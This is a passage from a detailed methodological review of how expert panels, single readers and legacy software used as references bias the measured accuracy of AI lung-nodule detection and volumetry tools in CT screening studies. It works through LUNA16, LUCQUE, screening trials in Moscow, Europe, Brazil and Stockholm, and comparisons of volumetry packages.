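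This left 2,290 nodules of at least 3 mm marked by at least one radiologist. At least two radiologists had marked 1,602 of them, at least three had marked 1,186, and all four had marked 777. The organisers kept the 1,186 marked by at least three radiologists as the nodules that software should find. They set aside the other 1,104, so marking one of these does not count for or against the software.

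Setio and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a disputed finding is usually a real abnormality of some kind, so a mark on it is not simply a false alarm. The rule also avoids penalising software over findings that radiologists could not agree on. But it makes the test easier in two ways, because missing a disputed nodule does not lower sensitivity and marking one does not add a false positive. Radiologist A, for example, had a sensitivity of 64% and 0.52 false positives per scan when disputed nodules were counted as nodules, and 81% and 1.12 when they were counted as normal. Under the LUNA16 approach, A would have the better figure from each, 81% and 0.52.

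Counting the disputed nodules could greatly lower the sensitivity measured on LUNA16, because they make up 48% of the total. The best combination of systems found over 95% of the 1,186 agreed nodules with fewer than one false positive per scan. If it also found 40% of the disputed ones, its sensitivity for all 2,290 would be about 69%. The 40% is an assumption, because the competition's score doesn't depend on how many disputed nodules a system finds.

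A screening programme can't set disputed nodules aside, because someone has to decide when the participant comes back. A high LUNA16 score is good evidence that software finds nodules most radiologists recognise, but weak evidence of how it handles borderline findings, where a second opinion would be most useful.

Four expert readers later reviewed findings from the best system and confirmed some nodules that the four original radiologists had missed. Before that review, the scoring would have counted such detections as errors.

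### LUCQUE: one reader and hidden test data

LUCQUE, the Québec dataset, was built in nearly the opposite way. All 1,678 of its scans come from a screening programme, and a single radiologist outlined the nodules without seeing the participants' medical history or the programme's findings.

Nobody can download the LUCQUE scans. Developers send their software to a secure platform, which runs it on the images and returns only summary results. This prevents them from training a product on the same scans that later test it. Developers may have done so, perhaps without realising, with LIDC-IDRI and LUNA16, which have been open to download for years.

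Secrecy protects the test from contamination but does not make the reference more accurate. The annotating radiologist marked nothing on 872 of the 1,678 scans. The programme's radiologists, however, had placed only 83 scans in Lung-RADS category 1 (no nodules or only clearly benign ones) and 51 in category 0 (incomplete), so at least 738 of the 872 had a category that implies some nodule. Many of those nodules may have been under 3 mm, which the annotating radiologist did not have to outline. If some were larger, correct detections of them by software would be counted as false positives.

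The outlines also depend on the reconstruction kernel. Each study includes a soft and a sharp reconstruction, and the annotation guide specified that the radiologist should work on the sharp one. Software measurements made on the soft images may differ from the reference for that reason alone.

Researchers can use LIDC-IDRI to see how much the choice of reader changes a result. LUCQUE provides a cleaner test, with more recent scans that all come from screening, but only 51 of them have a second reading. Topalis and colleagues plan to add outlines from more experts to LUCQUE, as well as the follow-up scans it needs to test growth measurement.

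### Reviewing only the disagreements

Many studies save expert time by sending a case to a panel or an arbitrator only when two earlier reads disagree. Sourlos, Pelgrim and colleagues (2024) did this in *Effect of emphysema on AI software and human reader performance*, using low-dose scans of 121 people. Of these, 39 had emphysema, a disease that destroys lung tissue and can make the lung look patchy. A trained reader supervised by a radiologist had already searched the scans for nodules, and the researchers then ran a commercial AI product on them.

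The AI and the reader agreed on 109 findings, which the researchers accepted as nodules without review. Two experienced radiologists reviewed the other 184 without knowing whether the AI or the reader had made each finding. They accepted 118 as true nodules, 49 from the AI and 69 from the reader. The reference therefore had 227 nodules, of which the AI had found 158 (70%) and the reader 178 (78%).

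This ranking depended on the panel's definition of a nodule, which included benign lymph nodes within the lung. When those lymph nodes were excluded, the AI's sensitivity was 79% and the reader's was 76%, a difference too small to rank one above the other.

Sourlos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 109 agreed findings may have been false and that the AI and the reader may both have missed some nodules. A rough calculation puts the number missed by both at 31. The AI found 109 of the reader's 178 nodules, or 61%. If the two miss nodules independently, the AI should also have found 61% of the nodules that the reader missed. It found 49 of these, which implies that the reader missed about 80 in all and that the AI missed 31 of them too. Adding those 31 to the reference lowers the AI's sensitivity from 70% to 61% and the reader's from 78% to 69%. The number missed by both is probably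 higher than 31, because faint nodules are hard for both to detect.

An error that the AI and the human reader both make raises both their scores. If they mistake the same scar for a nodule, both get credit for a correct detection, and if they overlook the same nodule, neither loses credit. Software that tends to make the same errors as the human reader benefits most, because more of its errors go unreviewed.

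*Validation of a commercially available CAD-system for lung nodule detection and characterization* (Paramasamy, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed scans when two human reads disagreed. A radiologist annotated 263 hospital CT scans without seeing the original reports. The annotations matched the reports on 230 scans, and a second radiologist, who could see both versions, decided the other 33. None of the readers saw the AI's results, so the AI could not influence the reference.

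This design has a different bias: it favours the radiologist, whose own marks helped to create the reference. Of the 183 nodules in the reference, the AI found 149 (81%) and the annotating radiologist 165 (90%). Whenever the radiologist and the report agreed, the radiologist was counted as correct by definition. A nodule that only the AI found was counted as a false positive without further review. In the emphysema study, the panel accepted 49 of the AI's 87 unmatched findings, so an unreviewed "false positive" label may be wrong.

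The reference was also weaker for size than for detection. Three radiologists helped decide whether a nodule was present, but the reference diameters and volumes came from the annotating radiologist's outlines. The limits of agreement for diameter, −1.95 to +2.90 mm, therefore describe how closely the AI matched one radiologist.

Screening programmes use similar shortcuts to assess staff. *The role of computer-assisted radiographer reporting in lung cancer screening programmes* used the original radiologist's report as the reference unless someone re-reviewed the scan. An extra nodule reported by the radiographer triggered a re-review, but a nodule that both readers missed usually did not.

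### When the panel sees the AI's answer

Chamberlin, Kocher and colleagues (2021), in *Automated detection of lung nodules and coronary artery calcium using artificial intelligence*, asked two expert radiologists to judge the nodules that an AI system had reported. Accepting a marked spot as a nodule is easier than noticing it unprompted, so a panel that starts from the AI's marks may agree with them more often than if it had read the scans unaided. Size measurements may be biased in the same way, because a reader may accept a plausible outline even if they would have drawn a different one.

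The study recorded a false-negative case only when the AI reported nothing and a radiologist, reading without the AI's result, found a nodule. A scan on which the AI marked one nodule and missed another did not meet that definition. This makes the AI's reported sensitivity of 100% less impressive.

Sourlos and colleagues hid the source of each finding, which stops a panel from favouring the AI or the human. But the panel is still influenced by being shown a spot and asked whether it is a nodule. To avoid that influence, the panel has to search the scan before seeing anyone's marks.

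### The cost of a full panel

The case for these shortcuts is that they save radiologists' time. *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* describes an initial attempt to recruit radiologists to outline nodules by hand, which proved infeasible. The study then relied on one radiologist, who spent nearly three years on scans from 1,179 patients, even though software drew the preliminary masks. Three independent readers would have needed about three times as many hours in total, plus time for any discussion.

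Reviewing only disagreements saves most of that effort. The arbitrator in the study by Paramasamy and colleagues read 33 scans instead of 263. Two reads with arbitration are clearly better than a single read. Nodules that both readers missed may not change the ranking of two AI products compared on the same scans.

Researchers can also estimate the errors missed by this design by sending the arbitrator a random sample of the agreed cases, mixed in with the disputed ones. If the arbitrator checked 50 of the 230 agreed scans and found no errors, the true error rate across all 230 would probably be below 6%, or about 14 scans. This would add 50 readings to the arbitrator's 33 and leave 180 agreed scans unchecked.

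## AI against expert panels in screening trials

Researchers have compared AI with expert panels on scans from several screening programmes. In one trial the AI missed far fewer nodules than the radiologists did, and in another programme it called nearly twice as many scans positive as the experts did. These results differ largely because the panels measured different things and the researchers counted different errors.

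### Six readers in Moscow

Lancaster and colleagues used 283 first-round scans from the Moscow screening programme. Every participant had at least one solid nodule, and none developed lung cancer within two years of the scan. Five thoracic radiologists measured each participant's largest solid nodule with semi-automated software, and a prototype of the AVIEW LCS system read the same scans alone. A panel of three radiologists and an IT technologist set the reference, classifying 83 of the nodules as 100 mm³ or larger and 200 as smaller.

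Negative misclassifications are nodules that a reader or the AI wrongly put below 100 mm³, and positive ones, or false alarms, are the reverse.

| Reader (software) | Negative misclassifications, share of 83 | Positive misclassifications, share of 200 | Total discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 (AVIEW) | 21 (25.3%) | 22 (11.0%) | 43 |
| Reader 2 (AVIEW) | 11 (13.3%) | 25 (12.5%) | 36 |
| Reader 3 (AVIEW) | 4 (4.8%) | 25 (12.5%) | 29 |
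| Reader 4 (Agfa) | 22 (26.5%) | 6 (3.0%) | 28 |
| Reader 5 (Siemens) | 35 (42.2%) | 15 (7.5%) | 50 |
| AI alone (AVIEW) | 8 (9.6%) | 53 (26.5%) | 61 |

The AI had the second-fewest negative misclassifications of the six readers but the most total discrepancies. Lancaster and colleagues based their conclusion on negative misclassifications, because a missed finding can delay a cancer diagnosis.

The total weights both kinds of error equally. If a negative misclassification counts w times as much as a positive one, each reader's score is w·NM + PM, where NM and PM are the numbers of negative and positive misclassifications and a lower score is better. The AI beats reader 5 when w is above 1.4, reader 1 above 2.4, reader 4 above 3.4 and reader 2 only above 9.3. It never beats reader 3, who made fewer errors of both kinds.

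A high weight is reasonable if the AI only filters scans, since a false alarm then gives a radiologist one extra scan to read. It would be harder to defend if the AI's category went straight to the participant, because a quarter of the people with small nodules would be unnecessarily called back early or referred.

The miss counts are also too small to fully rank the AI and the five readers. In an exact paired test, the AI's eight misses do not differ significantly from reader 2's 11 or reader 3's four. They are significantly fewer than the other three readers' 21, 22 and 35 misses, regardless of how much the missed nodules overlap.

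The AI had few misses partly because it classified many nodules as large. It measured 128 of the 283 at 100 mm³ or more, compared with 83 for the panel and between 63 and 104 for the radiologists. Only seven of its 53 false alarms involved nodules near the cutoff, between 90 and 110 mm³. Lancaster and colleagues suspect that attached structures caused many of the others, and they show a nodule that the AI measured at 149 mm³ because its outline included a vessel. The AI also mistook a scar beside the spine for a 376 mm³ nodule and a vein for a 233 mm³ nodule.

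Four of the eight misses were labelling errors. The AI found these nodules and correctly measured their solid component at 100 mm³ or more, but classed them as part-solid, so they did not count as solid nodules.

A single cut-off at 100 mm³ can also miss a large measurement error. The AI measured one nodule beside the pleura at 533 mm³, while reader 3, who could trim the outline by hand, measured it at 129.9 mm³. Both volumes are above the cut-off, but under the 2017 European scheme the first leads to a referral and the second to a repeat scan. Readers 1 and 2 had picked a different, smaller nodule as the largest in that scan, and the study counted their readings as negative misclassifications, so some of the radiologists' misses were errors in choosing the nodule rather than in measuring it.

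### Dividing by the right number

The paper divides the AI's misclassifications by all 283 participants, which gives 2.8% negative and 18.7% positive. But a negative misclassification was possible only for the 83 nodules that the panel put at or above the cut-off, and a positive one only for the 200 below it. With these denominators, which the table uses, the AI missed 9.6% of the larger nodules (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 18%) and raised a false alarm on 26.5% of the smaller ones.

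The correction matters when someone quotes the AI's figure alone or compares it with another study. If the researchers had added 283 people without nodules, the 2.8% would have fallen to 1.4% and the 9.6% would have stayed the same, although the AI had missed the same nodules. The correction does not change how the readers rank, since all six read the same nodules.

The AI's negative predictive value, the share of its negative calls that were right, was 95% (147 of 155). This also depends on the mix of cases. Software that called every nodule negative would have scored 71%, because 71% of the nodules were below the cut-off.

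Lancaster and colleagues also estimate that an AI filter would cut radiologists' workload by 77.4% to 86.7%. They added 283 imaginary participants without nodules to the 283 real ones, making 566. The AI had called 155 of the real participants negative, so the lower figure is (155 + 283) / 566 = 77.4%. The paper presents this as the lower limit, but the calculation assumes that the AI raises no false alarms in people without nodules. If the AI raised false alarms in 10% of them, the saving would be about 72%. The upper limit of 86.7% also excludes the 53 false alarms that the AI did raise.

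### How independent were the panel, the readers and the AI?

Readers 1, 2 and 3 measured nodules with semi-automated software from Coreline Soft, which also makes the AI. Readers 1 and 2 both recorded 59.7 mm³ in one published example, and readers 2 and 3 both recorded 168.4 mm³ in another. As in the NELSON analyses, identical volumes suggest that the readers accepted the same outline, including any errors in it.

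One of the panel's three radiologists had also taken part in the first reads, and so helped to judge their own measurements. That would favour that reader, not the AI. If the panel measured with AVIEW, its outlines may have resembled those of the AI and the first three readers, which could have favoured the AI. The paper does not name the panel's software or state whether the panel saw the earlier measurements.

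Two of the 14 authors, Donghoon Yu and Jaeyoun Yi, worked for Coreline Soft, and Yi held shares in it. According to the contribution statement, they contributed software and resources, and others did the formal analysis.

Lancaster and colleagues found that performance differed between individual radiologists but not notably between software packages. The discrepancy totals support this, with 43, 36 and 29 for the three AVIEW readers and 28 and 50 for the other two. But all three AVIEW readers had more false alarms and fewer misses than either of the others, which is what would happen if AVIEW drew slightly larger outlines. The AI's errors also lean towards false alarms rather than misses.

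Five readers are too few to show whether the software explains the difference in false alarms. Such a clean split would occur by chance one time in five, and only one person used each of the other packages, so the software's effect cannot be separated from that reader's habits. A better test would have every radiologist measure the same nodules with all three packages.

Mao and colleagues partly avoided the problem in their study of scans from Tianjin. The two radiologists had measured with different programs, but they settled their disagreements together using the Siemens program. Coreline Soft's outlines therefore did not decide the disputed cases, although two of the study's authors worked for the company.

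### 31 misses against 407

The most favourable result for AI comes from 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN, a European randomised trial. The trial was designed for 24,000 people at high risk and tests whether screening can safely be less frequent after a negative first scan (CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*). Walstra, Lancaster and colleagues analysed 3,678 of the trial's first-round scans in *Feasibility of AI as first reader* (2025). Radiologists and a later version of AVIEW LCS read the scans independently, and an expert panel provided the reference.

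| | AI | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Negative misclassifications | 31 | 407 |
| Panel put the nodule at 100–300 mm³ | 28 | 403 |
| Panel put the nodule above 300 mm³ | 3 | 4 |
| Missed referrals, out of 102 | 3 (2.9%) | 12 (11.8%) |

The study's abstract does not specify which scans the panel read, what it saw or which software it used, and each of these affects how much the result proves.

Scans that both the AI and the radiologists called negative probably never reached the panel, as in other studies that review only disagreements. The AI's 31 misses and the radiologists' 407 add up to the study's total of 438, so no scan is counted as a miss by both. If the panel had read every scan and the two missed nodules independently, the expected number missed by both would be 31 × 407 / B, where B is the number of scans that both correctly called indeterminate or positive. That is about 32 scans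 if B is 400 and about 16 if B is 800.

This hardly affects the comparison between the AI and the radiologists, because any unseen misses would add the same number to both totals and leave the gap at 376. It matters more for the claim that AI can rule out negative scans by itself, because another 32 misses would double the AI's total, from 0.8% to 1.7% of all scans.

What the panel saw and how it measured nodules could affect the gap between the AI and the radiologists, since 403 of the radiologists' 407 misses were in the 100–300 mm³ range. Suppose a radiologist measures a nodule at 95 mm³ and the AI measures it at 108 mm³. A panel that starts from the AI's outline, or uses software that draws a similar one, will tend to confirm a volume above 100 mm³ and record a miss by the radiologist. A panel that starts from the radiologist's outline may put the volume below 100 mm³ without recording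 an error by the AI, because the study did not count false alarms. Many screening nodules are close to 100 mm³, so a small shift in the panel's outlines could move a large number of them across that threshold.

Some of the 407 misses may also have been nodules that radiologists saw and dismissed as benign. In *Negligible impact of perifissural nodules in an AI-first reader workflow*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined perifissural nodules, which lie against the fissures between the lobes of the lung and are usually harmless lymph nodes. AI software cannot recognise them by shape, so it flags any that it correctly measures at 100 mm³ or more. On scans from the UK trial, a typical perifissural nodule was the only reason for review in 24 of 1,252 participants (1.9%), and none of these nodules was cancer. At the same rate, 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN would have about 70 such participants. Even if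 the radiologists had dismissed all of their nodules and the panel had counted them by size, more than 300 of the 407 misses would remain.

The referral figures are stronger evidence, partly because they use the right denominator. The radiologists would have missed 12 referrals and the AI three. Four of the radiologists' missed referrals, and all three of the AI's, involved nodules above 300 mm³ on the first scan. The radiologists' other eight involved nodules that were indeterminate at first and became positive after a three-month scan. The AI's advantage on referrals therefore comes mostly from nodules whose importance a later scan confirmed, so it depends less on the panel's first measurement. The difference between 12 and three is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.04 on an exact test), but a change of a few cases could alter that conclusion.

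Walstra and colleagues counted only negative misclassifications. Software that flagged all 3,678 scans would have had none, so the result needs to be read together with a false-alarm rate. The Moscow prototype was weakest on false alarms. *Potential for AI as first reader in lung cancer screening* (Ledda, Valsecchi and colleagues, 2026) used cancer diagnoses instead of a panel and reported a specificity of 75.7% for AI and 90.0% for human readers.

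Five of the 12 authors also co-wrote the Moscow paper, and both studies tested the same company's product. Tests of other products on the same scans would show whether the advantage extends to AI in general. In *Standardized platform to evaluate, compare, and analyze AI-based software for detection*, Ouyang, Togka and colleagues describe a system for running such tests on 560 trial scans that developers cannot access. It scores each product against the trial panel's consensus, so if the panel's outlines do resemble AVIEW's, competing products will be at a disadvantage.

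Independent tests would fill a gap, because vendors were involved in most of the studies that Paramasamy and colleagues reviewed. Their review, presented in the same conference session, covered 98 articles on commercial nodule software. Using AI to rule out scans would go beyond its current approval, since *ESR Essentials* describes the products on the European market as cleared to assist a radiologist.

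### A fixed expert reference in Brazil

In *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program* (dos Santos, Teles and colleagues, 2025), two thoracic radiologists, with 14 and two years' experience, assigned Lung-RADS categories to all 779 scans without seeing the AI's results and agreed on a final answer. The AI then classified the same scans. One author, Ivan Drokin, worked for Intellogic and had published the AI's design.

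The experts called 147 scans positive (category 3 or 4), and the AI called 272 positive. They agreed on 136 of these. The AI missed 11 of the experts' positives and added 136 of its own, so exactly half of its positive calls were right by this reference. (The paper also gives this share as 56.1%, which is the upper end of its confidence interval.)

Most of the added positives were scans on which the experts had also found nodules. The experts had put 126 of the 136 scans in category 2, which covers nodules that are small or look benign, and ten in category 1. If the experts measured a solid nodule at 5.8 mm and the AI measured it at 6.2 mm, the AI's result counted as a false positive, even if its measurement was closer to the true size. The AI also put 227 of the experts' category 2 scans in category 1, but none of those disagreements counted as errors because both categories are negative.

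The number of AI errors also depends on where the researchers set the cutoff between negative and positive. The table applies two cutoffs to the same categories from dos Santos and colleagues.

| Scans counted as positive | Experts | AI | Missed by the AI | False alarms by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 3 or 4 | 147 | 272 | 11 of 147 (7.5%) | 136 of 632 (21.5%) |
| Category 4 only | 52 | 119 | 2 of 52 (3.8%) | 69 of 727 (9.5%) |

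In one of the two category 4 misses, the AI assigned category 1 to a nodule that the experts had placed in category 4B, the second-highest. The paper's discussion incorrectly states that the software missed no category 4 scans. A later PET/CT scan showed nothing abnormal, and the nodule had not changed after a year. This was the AI's worst error against the expert reference, although the outcome suggests that the nodule was harmless. In another disagreement, the AI chose category 4B for a patient with tuberculosis, while the experts recorded a significant finding other than lung cancer.

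A radiologist later reviewed the AI's output, but the paper reports only the AI's failures from that review, not how many nodules the experts had missed. The software had missed 39 nodules larger than 6 mm, most of them subsolid. It had also drawn a poor outline around 86 of the 784 nodules it found; nearly all of those 86 were solid, and most were near the pleura. All nine cancers in the programme were positive on both readings, so none of the AI's 136 extra positives was one of these cancers, but dos Santos and colleagues still want future studies to check whether such findings include early cancers.

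### Diameter and volume in Stockholm

*The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* tested AI against a reference based on a different size measure, maximum diameter. Two radiologists read first-round scans of 990 women and classified nodules by this diameter, regardless of density. Nodules from 6 to under 8 mm were intermediate, and those of 8 mm or more were positive. The AI, Siemens's AI-Rad Companion, missed 23 of the intermediate or positive cases and put another six in too low a category. With these 29 errors, its sensitivity was 86%.

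When the researchers reclassified the 29 cases by ESTI's volume criteria, all were negative. This can happen with an elongated nodule. One measuring 8 × 4 × 4 mm would lead to a referral in the Stockholm study because of its maximum diameter, but its volume is only about 67 mm³, well below ESTI's lowest cut-off. Density also matters, because the software detects only solid nodules and the solid parts of part-solid ones. It could not detect a 9 mm pure ground-glass nodule, which was positive by the study's rules.

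Mao and colleagues had a similar conflict at the upper end of the size range. Their reference included a lesion of 39,810 mm³ that the AI did not mark, because the software treats anything above 30,000 mm³ as a mass. They counted it as a missed nodule.

The Stockholm study does not report the number of false alarms, which volume criteria would probably also change. A sensitivity of 86% with 29 false negatives implies about 207 intermediate or positive scans, leaving about 783 negative ones. The AI correctly classified 489 of these, so it must have raised a false alarm on roughly 290, or more than a third. The choice of diameter may have contributed, because the researchers used the AI's maximum 3D diameter while the radiologists measured on image slices. For the same outline, the longest line through the whole nodule is never shorter than the longest line in one slice, so this difference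 pushes the AI towards higher categories.

Both radiologists could see the AI's report while they read the scans, which may have made the AI look more accurate than it would have against a blinded panel.

Reclassifying only the 29 errors could lower the AI's count of misses but not raise it. A nodule that the AI and the radiologists both measured at over 6 mm might have a volume of 110 mm³ by the radiologists' outline and 90 mm³ by the AI's, which would be a new miss under ESTI's criteria. The Stockholm researchers suggest that the true sensitivity may be higher than 86%, but checking this would require volumes from both the AI and the radiologists for all 990 scans.

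## Using other software as the reference

Expert panels usually measure nodules with software, so their volumes depend partly on the program they use. Some researchers instead compare programs by running several on the same scans. As the reference, they use either one program's volumes or the clinical reading that radiologists made with that program's help.

The design needs no extra scans and little expert time. Every program measures the same scan, so breathing and the patient's position cannot explain the differences. But each difference combines the errors of two programs. Suppose program A measures a nodule at 100 mm³ and program B measures it at 120 mm³. B is 20% too high if A is the reference, A is 17% too low if B is the reference, and both may be wrong. Such a study can show whether a hospital could switch programs without changing anyone's follow-up, but not which program is more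 accurate.

### Seven packages and two thresholds

Soo, Edey and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of choice of volumetry software and nodule management guidelines on recall*, measured 156 nodules from the UKLS trial, all between 50 and 150 mm³, with seven volumetry packages and by manual diameter. Their reference was the type of package used in the NELSON trial, because European guidelines are based on that trial's volumes. They then calculated how many participants would be recalled for an early repeat scan based on each package's measurements, using the European cut-off of 100 mm³ and the British Thoracic Society (BTS) cut-off of 80 mm³.

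The trade site AuntMinnie published the recall rates for the six packages other than the reference.

| Package | Recalled at 100 mm³ | Recalled at 80 mm³ | No significant difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.1% | 26.7% | at 80 mm³ |
| 3 | 17.7% | 31.5% | at neither |
| 4 | 94.3% | 99.1% | at neither |
| 5 | 30.1% | 50.4% | at 100 mm³ |
| 6 | 10.0% | 19.1% | at 80 mm³ |
| 7 | 23.4% | 36.0% | at 100 mm³ |

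The 94.3% for package 4 is probably not a misprint, because Soo and colleagues report in their paper's highlights that one package overestimated nodule size, which led to "excessive recall rates". The overestimate must have been large, since a 60 mm³ nodule reaches 100 mm³ only if the software measures it 67% too large. Even without package 4, the recall rate at 100 mm³ ranged from 10.0% to 30.1%.

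Soo and colleagues seem to have compared every package, at both thresholds, with the NELSON package at 100 mm³. Recall rates of 23.4% and 30.1% both matched the reference at 100 mm³, so the reference's rate there was probably about 25%. Its rate at 80 mm³ should have been clearly higher, yet the packages that matched at 80 mm³ recalled only 19.1% and 26.7%. If every comparison was with NELSON at 100 mm³, packages 2 and 6 give smaller volumes, and a programme using them would need a cut-off near 80 mm³ to recall about as many people as NELSON's software does at 100 mm³. This fits the researchers' conclusion that the right threshold depends on the software. AuntMinnie instead took the results to mean that 100 mm³ is probably a more accurate threshold than 80 mm³, because packages 5 and 7 matched the reference at 100 mm³.

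Matching recall rates do not guarantee that two packages recall the same people. Soo and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the cases on which two packages disagree:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of cases that only the tested package would recall, and c is the number that only the reference would. If b and c are both 15, χ² is zero and the test shows no difference, even though the packages disagree on 30 cases.

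The researchers chose nodules close to the thresholds, so software would change the recall rate less among everyone screened than it did in the study. But such nodules are common in screening.

### Two AI tools in the HANSE trial

*Comparison of AI software tools for automated detection, quantification and categorization* (Kondrashova, Klimeš and colleagues, 2024) compared two AI tools on 946 first-round scans from HANSE, a German screening trial. The tools were Coreline Soft's AVIEW and a Siemens prototype called ChestCTExplore.

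The reference was the trial's final reading, which radiologists had made with AVIEW's help. A radiologist first read each scan alone. AVIEW then marked and measured nodules, and the radiologist rejected false marks and corrected volumes and nodule types. A second radiologist, who was not blinded, reviewed the scans in Lung-RADS categories 3 and 4. The Siemens prototype analysed the scans later, and its results did not influence the reference.

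The final reading contained 1,174 nodules of at least 34 mm³. AVIEW found 1,032 of them (88%) and the prototype found 782 (66%). For nodules of at least 113 mm³, AVIEW found 83% and the prototype found 72%.

The reference favours AVIEW. A nodule that the radiologist overlooked could be added to the reference if AVIEW marked it, but not if only the prototype did. The prototype marked 459 findings of at least 34 mm³ that were not in the final reading, and all counted as false positives. Some were clearly wrong, such as a bony spur and a metal object that AVIEW had also marked. But if a quarter of the 459 were real nodules that both AVIEW and the radiologist had missed, the prototype's sensitivity would be 70% and AVIEW's 80%, less than half the original gap. The reference did not depend entirely on AVIEW, which missed a mass of almost 6,000 mm³ that the final reading included.

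The two tools also measured the same nodules differently. Each figure in the table is the mean difference between two volumes, as a percentage of their average. A negative figure means the volume named first was smaller.

| Nodules | AVIEW minus prototype | Final reading minus AVIEW | Final reading minus prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −47% | +4% | −46% |
| 34 mm³ and over | −25% | +10% | −15% |
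| 113 mm³ and over | −10% | +21% | +11% |

A difference of −25% means the prototype's volume is 29% larger than AVIEW's. A nodule that AVIEW measures at 90 mm³ would be 116 mm³ on the prototype, above both the European and Lung-RADS cut-offs.

Part of the gap comes from how the tools define a nodule's edge, and neither definition is a mistake. AVIEW measures from the centre of one edge voxel to the centre of the opposite one, while the prototype measures from outer edge to outer edge and corrects for voxels that are only partly nodule. With voxels 0.7 mm wide, a sphere that is 5 mm across from edge to edge is 4.3 mm across from centre to centre. The larger diameter gives 57% more volume. For a 10 mm sphere, the difference is only 24%. This would explain why the tools disagreed most about small nodules.

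For nodules of at least 113 mm³, the final reading was closer on average to the prototype than to AVIEW, even though the radiologists had started from AVIEW's outlines. They evidently changed many of the larger volumes. Where they accepted AVIEW's outline unchanged, as they probably did for most small nodules, AVIEW's volume error was zero by definition.

Kondrashova and colleagues also compared the Lung-RADS category that each participant received.

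| Same Lung-RADS category | All participants | Categories 1 and 2 | Categories 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVIEW and prototype | 62% (kappa 0.45) | 64% (0.41) | 54% (0.45) |
| Final reading and AVIEW | 75% (0.55) | 76% (0.53) | 60% (0.40) |
| Final reading and prototype | 55% (0.33) | 55% (0.28) | 60% (0.41) |

AVIEW agreed with the final reading far more often than the prototype did, but only in categories 1 and 2. In categories 3 and 4, where a second radiologist had checked the result, each tool agreed with the final reading 60% of the time. AVIEW's overall advantage may therefore come more from its role in producing the reference than from better measurement.

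The paper attributes the 38% disagreement between the tools to their volume differences. Volume did account for most of the wrong categories among participants in categories 3 and 4 (17 of 26 for AVIEW and 18 of 26 for the prototype). In categories 1 and 2, missed nodules, false detections and wrong nodule types caused more than 90% of the errors, but many of these would not affect follow-up because both categories lead to a scan a year later. The 46% disagreement in categories 3 and 4 matters more because the category can determine whether a participant has a repeat scan in six months, one in three months or a biopsy.

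### Five programs with "little variation"

An older comparison appears to contradict these results. Diagnostic Imaging's *Five lung nodule measuring programs show little variation* describes a test of semi-automated programs from GE, MeVis, Philips, Siemens and Vital Images on 89 nodules from 56 NLST participants. A researcher clicked on each nodule, the program outlined it, and the researcher repeated the measurements a week later. Four programs successfully outlined 95% to 100% of the nodules, and the fifth outlined 86.5%. Correlations between the programs' volume measurements ranged from 0.79 to 0.99.

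The headline fits the programs' success rates better than their volume measurements. One program's volumes differed significantly from those of all four others, and the research group warned that volumes differ considerably when nobody adjusts the outlines. Two of the programs allowed manual correction, which increased volumes in one and decreased them in the other. For the program that had agreed least with the rest, correction raised the correlations from 0.79–0.93 to 0.88–0.99.

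High correlations between programs, like those between readers, can hide large differences in volume. In HANSE, AVIEW and the Siemens prototype had a correlation of 0.95, although their volumes differed by 47% on average. In *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment*, Tokur, von Stackelberg and colleagues (2026) studied 374 patients with incidental nodules (those found on scans done for other reasons). AVIEW LCS and Siemens's AI-Rad Companion had an intraclass correlation of 0.92 for nodule size, which the researchers call excellent. Yet AVIEW LCS gave a smaller mean diameter than AI-Rad Companion (11 mm against 13 mm) and a larger mean volume (1,238 mm³ against 989 mm³).

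The choice of nodules also partly explains the contrast between the studies. Soo and colleagues tested only nodules near the recall thresholds, where a small difference changes the outcome. In HANSE, half of the nodules that both tools found measured under 36 mm³ on AVIEW, and at that size the definition of the edge has a large effect on the measurement. Kondrashova and colleagues also compared the tools' uncorrected output, while the five-program study included corrected outlines.

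The age of the software is a weaker explanation. The five older programs only had to outline a nodule that a person had already selected, while the HANSE tools also had to find it and determine its type, so their results could differ in more ways. But the volumes measured by older programs were not reliably consistent with each other. *A comparison of six software packages for evaluation of solid lung nodules* (2009) tested semi-automated programs on scans from 20 patients, each scanned twice in one session. According to Kondrashova and colleagues, mean volumes differed significantly in 11 of the 15 possible pairs of programs.

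### Similar average sizes, different follow-up

Researchers can also compare products without making any of them the reference. *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* compared three current products this way on 740 routine hospital scans. Average diameters and volumes did not differ significantly between products, but the follow-up based on each product's measurements did.

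| | AI-Rad Companion | contextflow | Veolity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules due for a one-year scan under BTS rules | 26 of 350 (7%) | 44 of 308 (14%) | 18 of 331 (5%) |
| Median volume doubling time | 329 days | 1,106 days | 381 days |
| Doubling time of 400 days or less | 17 of 29 (59%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |

The one-year scan applies to solid nodules with a long axis of 5 to 6 mm. This range is only 1 mm wide, so a measurement difference of a fraction of a millimetre can put a nodule inside or outside it. Under the Fleischner Society's guidelines, which have no such range, follow-up did not differ significantly between the products.

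The differences in doubling time are harder to interpret, because each product measured its own selection of nodules and the researchers could not match them one to one. The products may also have reported slow growth differently. AI-Rad Companion put ten nodules in a separate group with growth under 25%, while the other two products put only one each in that group. One of contextflow's doubling times was 10,733 days, which over its average interval of 133 days means growth of less than 1%, far below measurement error. Including such nodules raises the median, but it can't explain the whole gap, since Veolity also included very slow growth and its median was only 381 days.

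### The argument for a legacy instrument

The argument for judging new software against the program used in the NELSON trial holds even if that program is inaccurate. NELSON's researchers measured nodules with it and found that people with nodules under 100 mm³ had a low risk of cancer. This finding therefore applies to nodules that the program measures at under 100 mm³, whatever their true volume.

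Suppose the old program, used in the trial, measures every nodule 20% too large, and a new one measures them correctly. The trial would have recorded a 90 mm³ nodule as 108 mm³ and classed it as indeterminate. The new program measures it at 90 mm³, so the participant waits for the next regular scan. The new program would do better in a phantom study, but it would put this participant in a different category from the one the trial's evidence supports.

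The remedy is to recalibrate the threshold. If the new program gives an average volume f(V) for a nodule that the old one measures at V, the new cut-off should be

T_new = f(T_old)

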